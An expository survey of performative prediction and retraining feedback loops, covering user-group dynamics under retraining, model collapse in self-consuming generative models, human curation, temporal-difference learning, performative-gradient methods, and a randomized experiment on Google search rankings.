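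If the service trains only once, the model's accuracy on each group stays constant, and the group with the highest accuracy comes to dominate the user base. Overall accuracy rises even though the model never changes, because poorly served users leave. The accuracy on each group is then an optimization principle, since it predicts which group will dominate in any set of groups.

With retraining, each group's accuracy depends on the current mix. Saig and Rosenfeld proved their main result for a service that always deploys the most accurate classifier available for its current users:

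1. The overall accuracy of any one classifier is the average of its group accuracies, weighted by the groups' shares. As a function of the shares, it is a straight line (or a flat plane, with more than two groups).
2. The best classifier's accuracy at each mix is the height of the highest line there. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, so it curves upwards like a bowl.
3. The slope of this edge is the slope of whichever line is highest, and the current classifier's group accuracies determine that slope. Overall accuracy therefore rises as better-served groups replace worse-served ones, which is the direction in which the population moves.

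Overall accuracy is thus a potential function for the mix of users. A convex function has its peaks at the corners of its range, where one group makes up the whole population, so every stable outcome has a single surviving group. (The theorem assumes that accuracy varies smoothly with the mix.)

Suppose a classifier has one setting t between 0 and 1. Its accuracy is 0.9 − 0.4(1 − t)² for group A and 0.9 − 0.4t² for group B. If A's share is p, the best setting is t = p, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.9 − 0.4p(1 − p).

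| Share of group A | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 0.836 | 0.756 | 0.804 |
| 0.8 | 0.884 | 0.644 | 0.836 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

An even split is an equilibrium, but it has the lowest overall accuracy of any mix. If either group has a slight majority, that majority grows until the other group is gone. Under the replicator equation, overall accuracy rises at a rate of p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two groups' accuracies. This rate equals the variance of group accuracy across users, so overall accuracy stops rising when all remaining users get the same accuracy.

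Either group, once it makes up the whole population, keeps the other out. Because of this mutual exclusion, the potential does not single out one winner, and retraining has no optimization principle here, although training once does. The group with higher accuracy can still lose. If B's accuracy were 5 percentage points higher at every setting, a population that starts with 60 percent A would still end with only A, at an accuracy of 0.90, although a population of only B would reach 0.95.

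### How groups can coexist

The proof works for any measure of loss if the classifier minimizes the same loss that drives the groups' growth. Real services rarely meet this condition because they train on a limited sample and usually minimize a smoother substitute for the error rate. When the condition fails, a potential still exists for two groups, as it does for any single parameter with a continuous slope, but it is no longer the overall accuracy and can peak at a mixture of the two groups.

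Saig and Rosenfeld gave an example with a support vector machine, a classifier that penalizes errors according to their distance from its decision boundary. When one class is rarer, this penalty biases the classifier against it. In the example, a different class is rare in each of two groups, so the biases cancel when both groups are present. If one group grows beyond half of the population, it loses more accuracy from the other's decline than it gains from its own growth, so the mixture is stable. The classifier is also more accurate when trained on the mixture than on either group alone.

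Memorization can stabilize a mixture too. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, even if that label is wrong. Suppose each group consists mostly of one class, and the labels of that class are noisy. A classifier trained on group A then makes errors mainly on A's common class, which is rare in B. It is therefore more accurate on B than on A, so B can grow whenever B is rare.

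When data is limited, a mixture of two groups can give higher accuracy than either group alone and still be unstable. Saig and Rosenfeld found this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photos in ten classes. One group had the original photos and the other had their mirror images. A neural network reached 92.6 percent accuracy when trained on either group alone and 93.5 percent when trained on an even mixture, because the mirrored photos act as extra training data. But each group did better when its own share was larger, so in a simulation of user growth, one group took over and the 0.9-point gain disappeared.

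A service can hold such a mixture in place by training as if the shares were reversed. When A has 60 percent of users, the service weights the examples as if A had 40 percent. In the made-up example, this lowers A's accuracy to 0.756 and raises B's to 0.836, so B grows back, but overall accuracy on current users falls from 0.804 to 0.788.

A second experiment, with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, produced a stable mixture without any correction. One group had mostly even digits and the other mostly odd ones, and 20 percent of the labels in each group's common classes were wrong. The network fitted 98.7 percent of its training labels, so it had memorized many of the wrong ones. The mixture settled at 80.4 percent accuracy. Because of the wrong labels, even perfect digit recognition would have reached only 84 percent.

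Both experiments used real images but no real users. Saig and Rosenfeld measured accuracy at several mixes of user groups and calculated how the groups would grow. It is unknown how strongly real groups of users respond to accuracy differences of a percentage point.

### Generative models trained on their own output

A generative model produces new text or images that resemble its training examples. Its outputs spread across the web, and developers collect some of them as training data for later models. Training usually maximizes the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training data, so the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

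If a developer trains only on the previous model's output and has unlimited samples, every model is stable, because no model fits a set of outputs better than the one that produced them. With finite samples, each round introduces sampling error, and nothing corrects it because later models train on data that contains it. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that a bell curve refitted to its own samples narrows towards a single point, a kind of progressive degradation that researchers call model collapse. With 10 samples per round, the curve's expected standard deviation falls by about 2.7 percent each time, to about 6 percent of its original value after 100 rounds. With 1,000 samples, it falls by about 0.025 percent per round.

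Bertrand and colleagues proved that mixing in real data makes retraining return to the best available model if it starts nearby, the model can approximate the real data well, and real examples outnumber synthetic ones by more than two to one. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues extended the result to any synthetic share below 100 percent, as long as the approximation is good enough (*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, 2024). In the ideal case where the model can match the real data exactly, the remaining error is multiplied each round by the synthetic share, so it halves when half of the data is synthetic.

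When a model is retrained by gradient steps on a mix of real data and its own samples, the log-likelihood of the real data is a potential function (as before, with unlimited samples). The model's own samples add nothing to the average gradient, because no small change to the model would improve its fit to them, so each step follows only the gradient from the real data. Without real data, the potential is flat, and even a small sampling error can move the model permanently.

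Bertrand and colleagues' theorem allows developers to reuse the original real data in every round, whereas earlier experiments by Alemohammad and others had suggested that they need fresh real data each time. In Bertrand and colleagues' tests with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, retraining on CIFAR-10 remained stable with as many synthetic images as real ones. On a dataset of 70,000 faces, it was stable only with fewer than one synthetic image for every two real ones. Training on synthetic images alone degraded the models on both datasets.

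*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example where only 10 percent of each round's data is fresh. Errors build up and the distribution gradually spreads out, so collapse does not always mean that outputs become more alike.

Another way to prevent collapse is to keep all the old data, even though the share of real data then falls towards zero. Suppose a developer estimates an average, and each new batch has a sampling error of the same typical size. If the developer replaces the data every round, the errors add up, and after 100 rounds the expected squared error is 100 times that of the first estimate. If the developer keeps all the data, the error from batch number t is weighted by 1/t, and the expected squared error never exceeds 1.65 times that of the first estimate. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in linear regression, replacing the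 data makes the test error grow without limit with probability 1, while keeping all of it prevents collapse with probability 1.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) allows each new batch to contain a different share of model output. For normal distributions, it states explicitly how these shares can vary if the estimates are to approach the true values. However, keeping old data is not always enough, because the guarantees also require the model to meet certain regularity conditions (*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, 2026).

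### When people select the outputs

Many image generators show several candidates and let the user pick one. Midjourney shows four, and the JourneyDB dataset contains only the images that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach and colleagues asked what happens when developers train models on such selections.

In their model, each output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it. A user who sees several candidates picks each with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If the number of candidates is very large, training on the selected outputs changes the share of each output to

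new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / (the average of e^r over all outputs).

This is the discrete-time replicator equation, with outputs as the types, the model's distribution as the population, and e^r as the payoff. The reward is an optimization principle because, among any set of outputs the model can produce, repeated retraining concentrates probability on the one with the highest reward.

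Ferbach and colleagues proved that with K candidates per choice, the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (the variance of e^r) / (the highest value of e^r).

Suppose half of a model's images have e^r = 2 and the rest have e^r = 1, and users see very many candidates. The odds in favour of the better kind double each round, so its share goes from 50 percent to 67, 80 and 89 percent. The average of e^r goes from 1.5 to 1.67, 1.8 and 1.89. Progress slows because it depends on variation in reward, which selection reduces. In the end, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward, though it can keep some variety among them.

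Repeated selection and retraining closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to increase a reward based on human preferences and penalize it for moving away from its starting point. With many candidates, t rounds give exactly the model that RLHF would give with a penalty weight of 1/t. Each further round therefore has the same effect as weakening the RLHF penalty, although nobody has specified a reward or a penalty.

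In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500, using an image classifier in place of human users. When the reward was the classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its prediction, whatever the class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A reward can therefore favour certain kinds of output even when nobody intended it to.

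Mixing in real data limits this loss of diversity. With two real images for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly equally common, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The model settles at a compromise between fitting the real data and increasing the reward, whereas without selection it would settle at the best fit to the real data.

Later, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) allowed users to have different preferences and proved convergence in cases that the standard contraction argument does not cover (*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*). *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data does not protect a model from curators who deliberately make misleading choices.

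### When preferences follow the model

The reward is a fixed objective only if the model does not influence what people like. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. If training uses only selected outputs, any kind of output can be the final winner. A model that produces mostly cats, for users who like cats, increases both the supply of cats and the taste for them, and the same is true of airplanes. This is another case of mutual exclusion, so no optimization principle exists.

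Wei and colleagues proved that if the synthetic share of the data is small enough, the model and the preferences together converge to the same equilibrium from any starting point. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with only synthetic data, an initial preference for airplanes raised airplanes from about 10 percent of the output to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats led to cats instead. With 90 percent real data, the output stayed close to equal proportions with either initial preference.

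The experiment is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem. Preferences moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's output in each round, so a fixed preference for airplanes would probably have produced much the same collapse. For the experiment's settings, the theorem guarantees a single equilibrium only if the synthetic share is below about one part in ten billion. The runs with 10 percent synthetic data were stable despite being far above that share, which suggests that the true limit is much higher.

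Wei and colleagues also chose the real data to protect particular classes. They wanted each of four classes to make up at least 8 percent of the output, and assumed that images of these classes were expensive to collect. Real data with equal numbers of images from all ten classes missed this target when half of the training data was synthetic. Real data selected to meet the target did so with 67 percent synthetic data, and cost about two thirds as much as an equal mix that also met it.

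### Learning values from estimated values

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards. To look ahead, it needs to know the value of each state it can be in, which is the total reward it can expect from there on. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a discount factor c between 0 and 1 for each step. (Most papers write this factor as γ, which here already stands for the curvature of the loss.) If the agent receives reward r and moves from state s to state s', then on average

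value of s = r + c × (value of s').

Temporal-difference learning, or TD, uses this equation to learn without waiting for all the later rewards. After each step, the agent calculates a target, r + c × V(s'; θ), from its own current estimate V of the next state's value. It then adjusts θ to bring V(s; θ) closer to the target:

θ ← θ + η × (r + c × V(s'; θ) − V(s; θ)) × (the gradient of V(s; θ)).

The target also depends on θ, but the update treats it as a constant. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) identifies TD's missing term as the gradient of the next state's estimated value.

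Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, describe TD with a loss H(θ, θ'), in which θ sets the targets and θ' is fitted to them. H has the same form as the decoupled risk. Like repeated gradient descent, TD takes one gradient step in θ' and then updates the targets. Fitted value iteration, a related method, minimizes H exactly over θ' before each update, like repeated risk minimization. The main difference from the bank and coin examples is that the agent produces the feedback itself, by calculating targets from its own estimates. The environment's rewards and transitions need not change.

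Asadi and colleagues proved that both methods converge if a change in θ always affects the slope of H less than an equal change in θ' does. This is the condition εβ/γ < 1 in different notation. The result also covers agents that keep their targets fixed for several gradient steps, which is common with neural networks and corresponds to lazy deployment.

Without the condition, TD can diverge even on a trivial problem. In a standard example, all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. State 1 leads to state 2, and the agent estimates their values as θ and 2θ. If it updates only state 1, the target is 2cθ, and each exact refit multiplies θ by 2c. With c = 0.9, θ grows by 80 percent per round. TD with a linear estimate cannot diverge if the agent updates states in proportion to how often it visits them in the long run and suitably reduces its step size over time.

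### Why the TD update is not a gradient

In one example, an agent cycles through states 1, 2 and 3 in that order and keeps a separate estimate for each. The target for state 1 uses the estimate for state 2, so raising the estimate for state 2 changes the update for state 1. But raising the estimate for state 1 has no effect on the update for state 2, because the target for state 2 uses the estimate for state 3. The Jacobian of the update is therefore not symmetric, so the update is not the gradient of any function. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) makes the same argument for linear estimates in general.

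Suppose c = 0.9, the estimate for state 1 is off by 1, and the other two estimates are correct. If the agent replaces all three estimates with their targets in each round, the errors change as follows.

| Round | Error in state 1 | Error in state 2 | Error in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |

The error moves backwards around the cycle and shrinks by 10 percent each round. Like the model under quarter-turn feedback, the process spirals towards a stable point without following the slope of any function.

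Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, found an exception. If the agent moves from s to s' as often as from s' to s in the long run, then the average TD update is exactly a gradient step, even for a neural network. The function it reduces is

c × (half the average squared change in the error from one state to the next) + (1 − c) × (the average squared error).

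An agent that moves around the three states in either direction with equal probability meets this condition. The estimates of any two neighbouring states then affect each other's targets equally. Ollivier points out that the condition is restrictive, because the agent must be able to undo every move. It suits problems such as navigating a network of two-way streets.

Liu and Olshevsky (2020) proved in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* that part of this structure still holds for one-way movement if the estimates are linear. They use the same function but measure errors from the point where TD converges. Apart from a constant factor, the average TD update makes as much progress towards that point as a gradient step on the function would, but it may also move sideways. For the three-state cycle, the function has the same formula as for the agent that moves both ways, whose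 average update is in the direction of steepest descent.

This explains why TD converges, but like the risk on the equilibrium data, the function depends on the end point.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyzes stability using only the Jacobian, without such a function. If the Jacobian is negative definite, small enough steps always lead closer to the stable point. The three-state cycle meets this condition for any c below 1.

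### What TD converges to

TD converges to the solution of the projected Bellman equation when its estimates are linear and it updates each state in proportion to how often the agent visits it. If the agent calculates new targets from this solution and finds the best linear fit to them, it gets the same estimates back. The solution therefore meets the definition of a stable model, with targets in place of data. As Ollivier notes, it is generally not the best linear fit to the true values.

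For example, suppose an agent alternates between two states, with c = 0.5. It receives a reward of 1 when it leaves state 1 and nothing when it leaves state 2, so the true values are 1.333 and 0.667. The agent estimates these values as θ and 2θ, and no choice of θ makes both estimates correct.

| Method | θ | Estimate for state 1 | Estimate for state 2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
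| Best fit to the true values | 0.533 | 0.533 | 1.067 | 0.40 |
| TD | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| Minimizing H(θ, θ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |

The last row is the counterpart of the performatively optimal model, because H(θ, θ) measures the estimates against targets computed from those same estimates. Minimizing it makes the estimates as consistent with their own targets as possible. Here the minimizer estimates zero everywhere, which is further from the truth than the TD solution. Asadi and colleagues report that following the full gradient of this loss often finds worse solutions than TD in practice.

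### Mutual influence and one-way influence

In the prediction game, adding a few users to group B changes the accuracy for group A by exactly as much as adding the same number to group A changes the accuracy for group B. This symmetry holds because a single classifier maximizes total accuracy over both groups. It generally fails if the classifier maximizes something other than the accuracy users respond to. When outputs are selected under fixed preferences, one output's share has no effect on another's reward, and outputs compete only because every share is divided by the same average. In TD, one state's estimate can affect another state's target without the reverse being true.

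When a retraining process has no objective, approximately minimizing the loss in each round may not be enough for it to converge. *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses* (D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues, 2024) studies a broad class of problems that includes this kind of value estimation and games between two networks. Its method replaces each problem with a series of ordinary losses, which the trainer minimizes only approximately. If the underlying problem is to minimize a smooth function, closing any fixed fraction of the gap to each loss's minimum is enough for convergence. The paper also constructs a case without such a function, in which a trainer who halves the gap every round still moves away from the solution because the approximation errors add to the rotation.

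## Estimating the feedback and finding the optimum

Retraining leads the coin's forecaster to the stable model, θ = 0.267, but the performative risk keeps falling until θ = 0.4. To reach that lower risk, the forecaster needs to know how the coin would respond to a model that is not in use.

### The two terms of the gradient

Let p_θ(z) be the probability of record z when model θ is running. The performative risk is the sum of ℓ(z; θ) × p_θ(z) over all possible records, so θ affects both factors. By the product rule,

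gradient of PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) × ∇log p_θ(z)], where z follows D(θ)

and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The first term is the change in loss on the current data. The second is the change that occurs because some records become more common and others rarer.

For the coin, the first term is 1.5θ − 0.4. To find the second, note that after X = +1, heads gives a loss of (0.5 − θ)² and tails a loss of (0.5 + θ)². A small increase in θ raises the frequency of heads by a quarter of that increase and lowers the frequency of tails by the same amount. The second term is therefore

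0.25 × [(0.5 − θ)² − (0.5 + θ)²] = −0.5θ.

The case X = −1 gives the same result.

| Gradient | Formula | Zero at | Steps from θ = 0.2 with η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term only | 1.5θ − 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.225, 0.241, 0.250 |
| Both terms | θ − 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.250, 0.288, 0.316 |

One deployment provides everything needed for the first term. It also provides the losses in the second term, but not how quickly each record would become more or less common as the model changes. To estimate that rate, the forecaster has to compare data from at least two models.

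Retraining produces such data as a by-product but does not use them to estimate the feedback. A forecaster who retrains from 0.2 to 0.25 sees the coin's lean go from 0.25 to 0.2625. If the response is a straight line, its slope is 0.0125/0.05 = 0.25, and the optimum follows from the formula μ/(1 − 2ε). But these two models are so similar that estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 59,000 tosses under each. With models at 0 and 0.5, about 570 tosses each would be enough. Successive models become even more alike as retraining converges, so a deployer who wants to find the optimum usually has to try models that retraining would never produce.

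### When the performative risk is convex

Gradient descent is guaranteed to reach the optimum only if the performative risk is convex. Otherwise, it can end at a local minimum that is not the optimum. As the coin example showed, the performative risk may not be convex even when the loss is. The coin's decoupled risk contains the term −2εθθ', which becomes the concave term −2εθ² when the deployed model is also the candidate.

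Miller and colleagues found a condition, mixture dominance, that limits this effect. Suppose a deployer pools equal amounts of data from two models. Under mixture dominance, every candidate's expected loss on data from the model halfway between them is no higher than its expected loss on the pooled data. The same holds for every other proportion. The coin meets the condition because its lean is a linear function of θ. If the assumptions of the convergence theorem also hold, the performative risk has curvature of at least γ − 2εβ. For the coin, this bound is 2 − 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1, which equals the curvature of its performative risk.

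The guarantee requires ε to be below γ/(2β), which is half the limit below which retraining converges. Between the two limits, retraining can converge to the worst model, as it does for the coin with μ = 0 and ε = 0.8.

Some problems stay convex however strong the feedback is. Miller and colleagues give the example of a forecast of the winning margin in an election, where a large predicted margin keeps people from voting. If the forecast and the shift it causes in the actual margin are both linear in θ, the error is linear too, so its square is convex. The earlier example, in which the outcome is 1 + 1.5θ, is also convex. Retraining moves away from the stable model at −2, but the performative risk, (1 + 0.5θ)² plus a constant, has its minimum there. Small enough gradient steps with both terms therefore reach −2 from any starting point.

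### Estimating the gradient from deployments

The simplest approach is to run slightly different models and compare their losses. At θ = 0.25, the forecaster could try 0.2 and 0.3, which have performative risks of 0.190 and 0.175. The estimated slope is −0.015/0.1 = −0.15, which is correct. With more parameters, each trial changes the model in a random direction. This derivative-free search needs no information about how the data respond, but it is slow. According to Miller and colleagues, getting within Δ of the lowest risk generally takes a number of records proportional to d²/Δ², where d is the number of parameters.

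Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, sped up the search by using the data themselves as well as the average loss. Their method, performative gradient descent (PerfGD), requires the deployer to know what type of distribution the data follow, such as a bell curve with a fixed spread. The deployer doesn't need to know how the distribution's parameters f(θ), such as the mean, depend on the model.

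1. For the first few rounds, take ordinary gradient steps, and record each model along with an estimate of f from its data.
2. In each later round, estimate f again and calculate the first term of the gradient as usual.
3. Estimate the slope of f by comparing recent changes in f with recent changes in the model.
4. Use this slope and the formula for the distribution to calculate the second term.
5. Take a step that follows both terms.

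On the coin with η = 0.25, PerfGD produces the models 0.2, 0.225, 0.269, 0.302 and 0.326. The first step is an ordinary gradient step, and the third model is past the stable point. PerfGD starts with at least as many deployments as the model has parameters, then uses one deployment per step.

Its weak point is step 3, which divides one small change by another. This magnifies the noise in f when the steps are short and misses any curvature in the response when they are long. The noise gets worse near the optimum, where the steps shrink. The main convergence theorem therefore assumes that the estimated gradient stays above some minimum size, which in effect serves as a stopping rule for the deployer. The theorem covers one parameter and normally distributed data with a fixed variance, and it assumes that the performative risk is convex.

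Izzo and colleagues tested PerfGD only on synthetic data. In one simulation, a seller set the prices of five goods, and demand fell as prices rose. Full retraining kept every price at the maximum of 5, because a higher price always brings in more money when the sales data is held fixed. PerfGD found the prices with the highest revenue. In a simulated spam filter, it lowered the performative risk by about 9 percent compared with repeated gradient descent. The same researchers later developed a version for populations that respond gradually (Izzo, Ying and Zou, *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, 2021). There, the change in the data after one round can be smaller than the model's eventual effect.

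At each step, the method in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) deploys the current model and two variants for each parameter, one with its value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, so it doesn't rely on earlier models. With ten parameters, that makes 21 deployments per step. In return, the convergence guarantee also covers counts, yes-or-no outcomes and many other types of data, although it only ensures reaching a point where the gradient is close to zero. The bound on the number of records is no better than for derivative-free search, but in the paper's experiments the method converged faster and more consistently than the methods it was compared with.

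### Fitting a response model

A deployer can also explore once, fit a model of the whole distribution map, and then compute the optimum from that model. Miller and colleagues worked out this two-stage method for location families, in which each record is z = z₀ + Mθ. Here z₀ is what the record would have been without feedback, and M is an unknown matrix.

1. Draw n models at random, run each one and collect a record from it. Estimate M by a linear regression of the records on the models.
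2. Run the model θ = 0 to collect n records without feedback.
3. Choose the θ with the lowest average loss on the simulated records z₀ + Mθ.

The third step needs no new data. If each record has about as many values as the model has parameters, the method needs a number of records proportional to d/Δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten parameters and Δ = 0.01 require 1,000 records, compared with 1,000,000 for derivative-free search. In the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, a few thousand records were enough, while derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million. The simulation favours the two-stage method because the simulated applicants respond exactly as the method assumes.

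Drawing a new model for every record is practical only if each person responds to the model they personally face. If applicants respond to a scoring rule that everyone knows, each random model requires a full deployment.

Real responses rarely match a formula. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2023) asked what happens if the response model is wrong. Suppose its estimate of each candidate's performative risk is off by at most e. The candidate with the lowest estimate then has a true risk at most e above that estimate. Its estimate is no higher than the estimate for the true optimum, which is at most e above the optimum's true risk. The chosen candidate's true risk is therefore at most 2e above the lowest possible.

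The error e has two parts, sampling error and misspecification. Sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. Misspecification, the error from using the wrong formula, remains however much data the deployer collects. In simulations where the true response had a curved component that the fitted model lacked, the excess risk fell quickly and then levelled off above zero.

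Suppose the coin's forecaster wrongly assumes that the coin would be fair without forecasts, and so models the coin's lean as bθ for some b. The forecaster tries models spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and gets a best fit of b = 0.85. The optimum under this response model is θ = 0.5, which has a true performative risk of 0.175. This is higher than the true minimum of 0.170 but lower than the stable model's 0.179. If the coin instead has a lean of 0.2 whatever the forecast, the same assumption also leads to θ = 0.5, but the risk is then 0.30, compared with 0.21 for ordinary retraining.

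The forecaster can catch such errors by deploying the chosen model and comparing its actual loss with the predicted loss. For the responsive coin, the wrong response model predicts a loss of 0.075 at θ = 0.5, less than half the true value.

Lin and Zrnic also give a bound for populations in which most people behave as the model predicts. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and 5 percent of people behave differently, misspecification adds at most 0.2 to the risk. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the same kind of bound and concludes that the plug-in optimum is accurate if there is enough data and the misspecification is small.

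Choosing a formula requires knowledge of the people involved. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the standard model of strategic classification, which assumes that applicants are perfectly rational, predicts abrupt jumps in behaviour that often do not occur in reality.

If forecasts affect only the outcome, the deployer can instead learn the response from its records, by predicting the outcome from each person's features and the forecast they received. This requires some variation in forecasts that the features don't explain. A fixed model gives everyone with the same features the same forecast, so the deployer may not be able to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the features. Adding random noise to the forecasts solves this. Rounding them can too, because people with almost identical features can then receive different forecasts. In Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic's experiments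 on US census data with simulated feedback, using the forecast as an input could make predictions worse if the forecasts had no such variation.

### Searching without a response model

If the performative risk is not convex and there is no good formula for the response, the deployer has to search the whole range of models. This search resembles a bandit problem, in which a player tries one option at a time and sees only that option's payoff. But the deployer can also calculate how any other model would have done on the data it collects, and *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) uses this extra information.

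Suppose the deployer has run θ and is considering θ'. It knows DPR(θ, θ') from the data. The only unknown is how much the loss would change if the data shifted in response to θ'. This change is at most L_zε times the distance between the two models, where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit change in a record. The deployer can therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on PR(θ'), and discard θ' if its lower bound is above the risk of a model it has already run.

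For the coin, L_zε is 0.25. Suppose the forecaster runs 0.2 and 0.4, with risks of 0.190 and 0.170. On the data from 0.2, the stable model has a loss of 0.188, and the shift in the data could lower this by at most 0.25 × 0.067, or 0.017. Its performative risk is therefore at least 0.171, which is higher than the 0.170 measured at 0.4, so the forecaster can discard the stable model without running it. With unlimited tosses, the forecaster can use these two deployments to discard every model except those between about 0.27 and 0.45. A standard bandit method would use only the two measured risks and the fact that the performative risk changes by at most 2.25 per unit of θ. It could discard only the models between about 0.19 and 0.21.

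This method needs an upper limit on ε, but no convexity and no formula for the response. It can take a very large number of deployments. Over T rounds, the total excess risk grows at most like

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (L_zε)^(d/(d+2)),

apart from logarithmic terms. Here d is at most the number of parameters, and is smaller if few models come close to the optimum. With d = 5, halving the average excess can take 128 times as many deployments. Without feedback the second part disappears, and four times as many are enough.

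### Choosing a method

| Method | What the deployer must know or assume | Deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative-free search | Convex performative risk | Many small variations of the current model |
| PerfGD | Type of distribution, smooth response, convex performative risk | One per step, after an initial period |
| Hamaguchi and colleagues | Type of distribution, smooth response, convexity to be sure of the optimum | Two per parameter plus one, at every step |
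| Two-stage and plug-in methods | Approximate formula for the response | One varied batch, then none |
| Bandit search with data | Upper limit on ε | Increases steeply with the number of parameters |

Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic describe the main trade-off in using a response model. Without one, a method has a large statistical error but no misspecification error. Adding one usually makes the statistical error small, but the estimates may be systematically wrong if the model is misspecified. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that a deployer who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it can train a nearly optimal model without real deployments.

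A reasonable rule is to start by measuring the feedback with a few clearly different models. If it is so weak that the stable and optimal models must be close together, ordinary retraining is good enough. Otherwise:

- If the deployer has a plausible formula for the response and can run varied models, it should fit the formula, calculate the optimum and check the predicted loss against the real one.
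- If it has no such formula but knows the type of distribution and has reason to expect a convex performative risk, it should estimate gradients. PerfGD suits a deployer who can run only one model at a time, and the method of Hamaguchi and colleagues suits one who can run many variants.
- If the performative risk may have several valleys, bandit search is an option for models with a handful of parameters.
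- If the model has many parameters, deployments are scarce and nobody knows the form of the response, none of these methods is practical.

All of them expose people to models that the deployer already suspects are worse. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic list safe exploration as an open problem.

### Measuring influence in online search

The algorithms above have mostly run on simulated feedback. The best field evidence concerns a simpler question: how much a search engine can redirect its users by rearranging results. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2.42 billion euros because Google had favoured its own price-comparison service, placing it in prominent boxes and moving rival services down the page. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

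Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect of such changes without access to Google's algorithm. They built a Chrome extension that hid each page of search results for about 40 milliseconds, too briefly for users to notice, while it selected an arrangement at random. The extension could swap two of the top three results, hide advertisements and shopping boxes, or do both. It left some pages unchanged as a control. Users who repeated a search saw the same arrangement. The extension recorded the positions of clicks but not the search terms.

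The researchers recruited the 85 participants personally or by email, and the participants used the extension between September 2023 and January 2024. They produced 56,971 clicks. The researchers removed clicks from each person's first four days and from pages that the extension could not reliably rearrange, which left 45,625. Almost 99 percent of the clicks were on Google.

| Change on Google | Effect on clicks |
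|---|---|
| First result moves to second place | Its click rate falls from 43 to 24 percent |
| First result moves to third place | Its click rate falls by 27 percentage points |
| Second result moves to third place | It loses 39 percent of its clicks |
| Shopping box appears | First result loses 23 percent of its clicks |
| Ads and shopping box appear, and first result moves to second place | First result loses 66 percent of its clicks |

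The last two rows cover only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3 percent of the total. Because the extension could not add boxes, the researchers hid existing ones and used the resulting pages as the baseline.

Whichever result was at the top got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tested were close to performatively stable. A search engine that reordered these results by their average clicks would therefore tend to keep whatever order it started with. But Google's original order contained information about relevance, since its first result got more clicks at the top than the other results did there.

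The randomization makes this strong evidence about what caused the changes in clicks, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect for all users, because the participants were not a random sample. The analysis also assumes that the arrangement of results in one search did not affect behaviour in the next, so the researchers kept the changes small. An earlier experiment on Bing, which formed part of the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. The Commission had reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a shift of two positions.

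Earlier estimates came from situations that resemble experiments. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a study of search advertising in which the first slot received 0.0048 more clicks per view than the second, an increase of 21 percent. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic cite a study of the review site Yelp in which an extra half-star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often.

### Performative power and sensitivity

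These experiments estimate what *Performative Power* defines as the ability of a firm to change people's outcomes through its algorithm. For a population of n people or searches, a current action a₀ and a list of alternatives A,

performative power = the largest value, over all a in A, of (1/n) × Σ E|z_a₀(q) − z_a(q)|.

Here z_a(q) is the outcome for person or search q under action a. In the search experiment, the outcome is 1 if the user clicks the result that Google would have placed first, and 0 otherwise.

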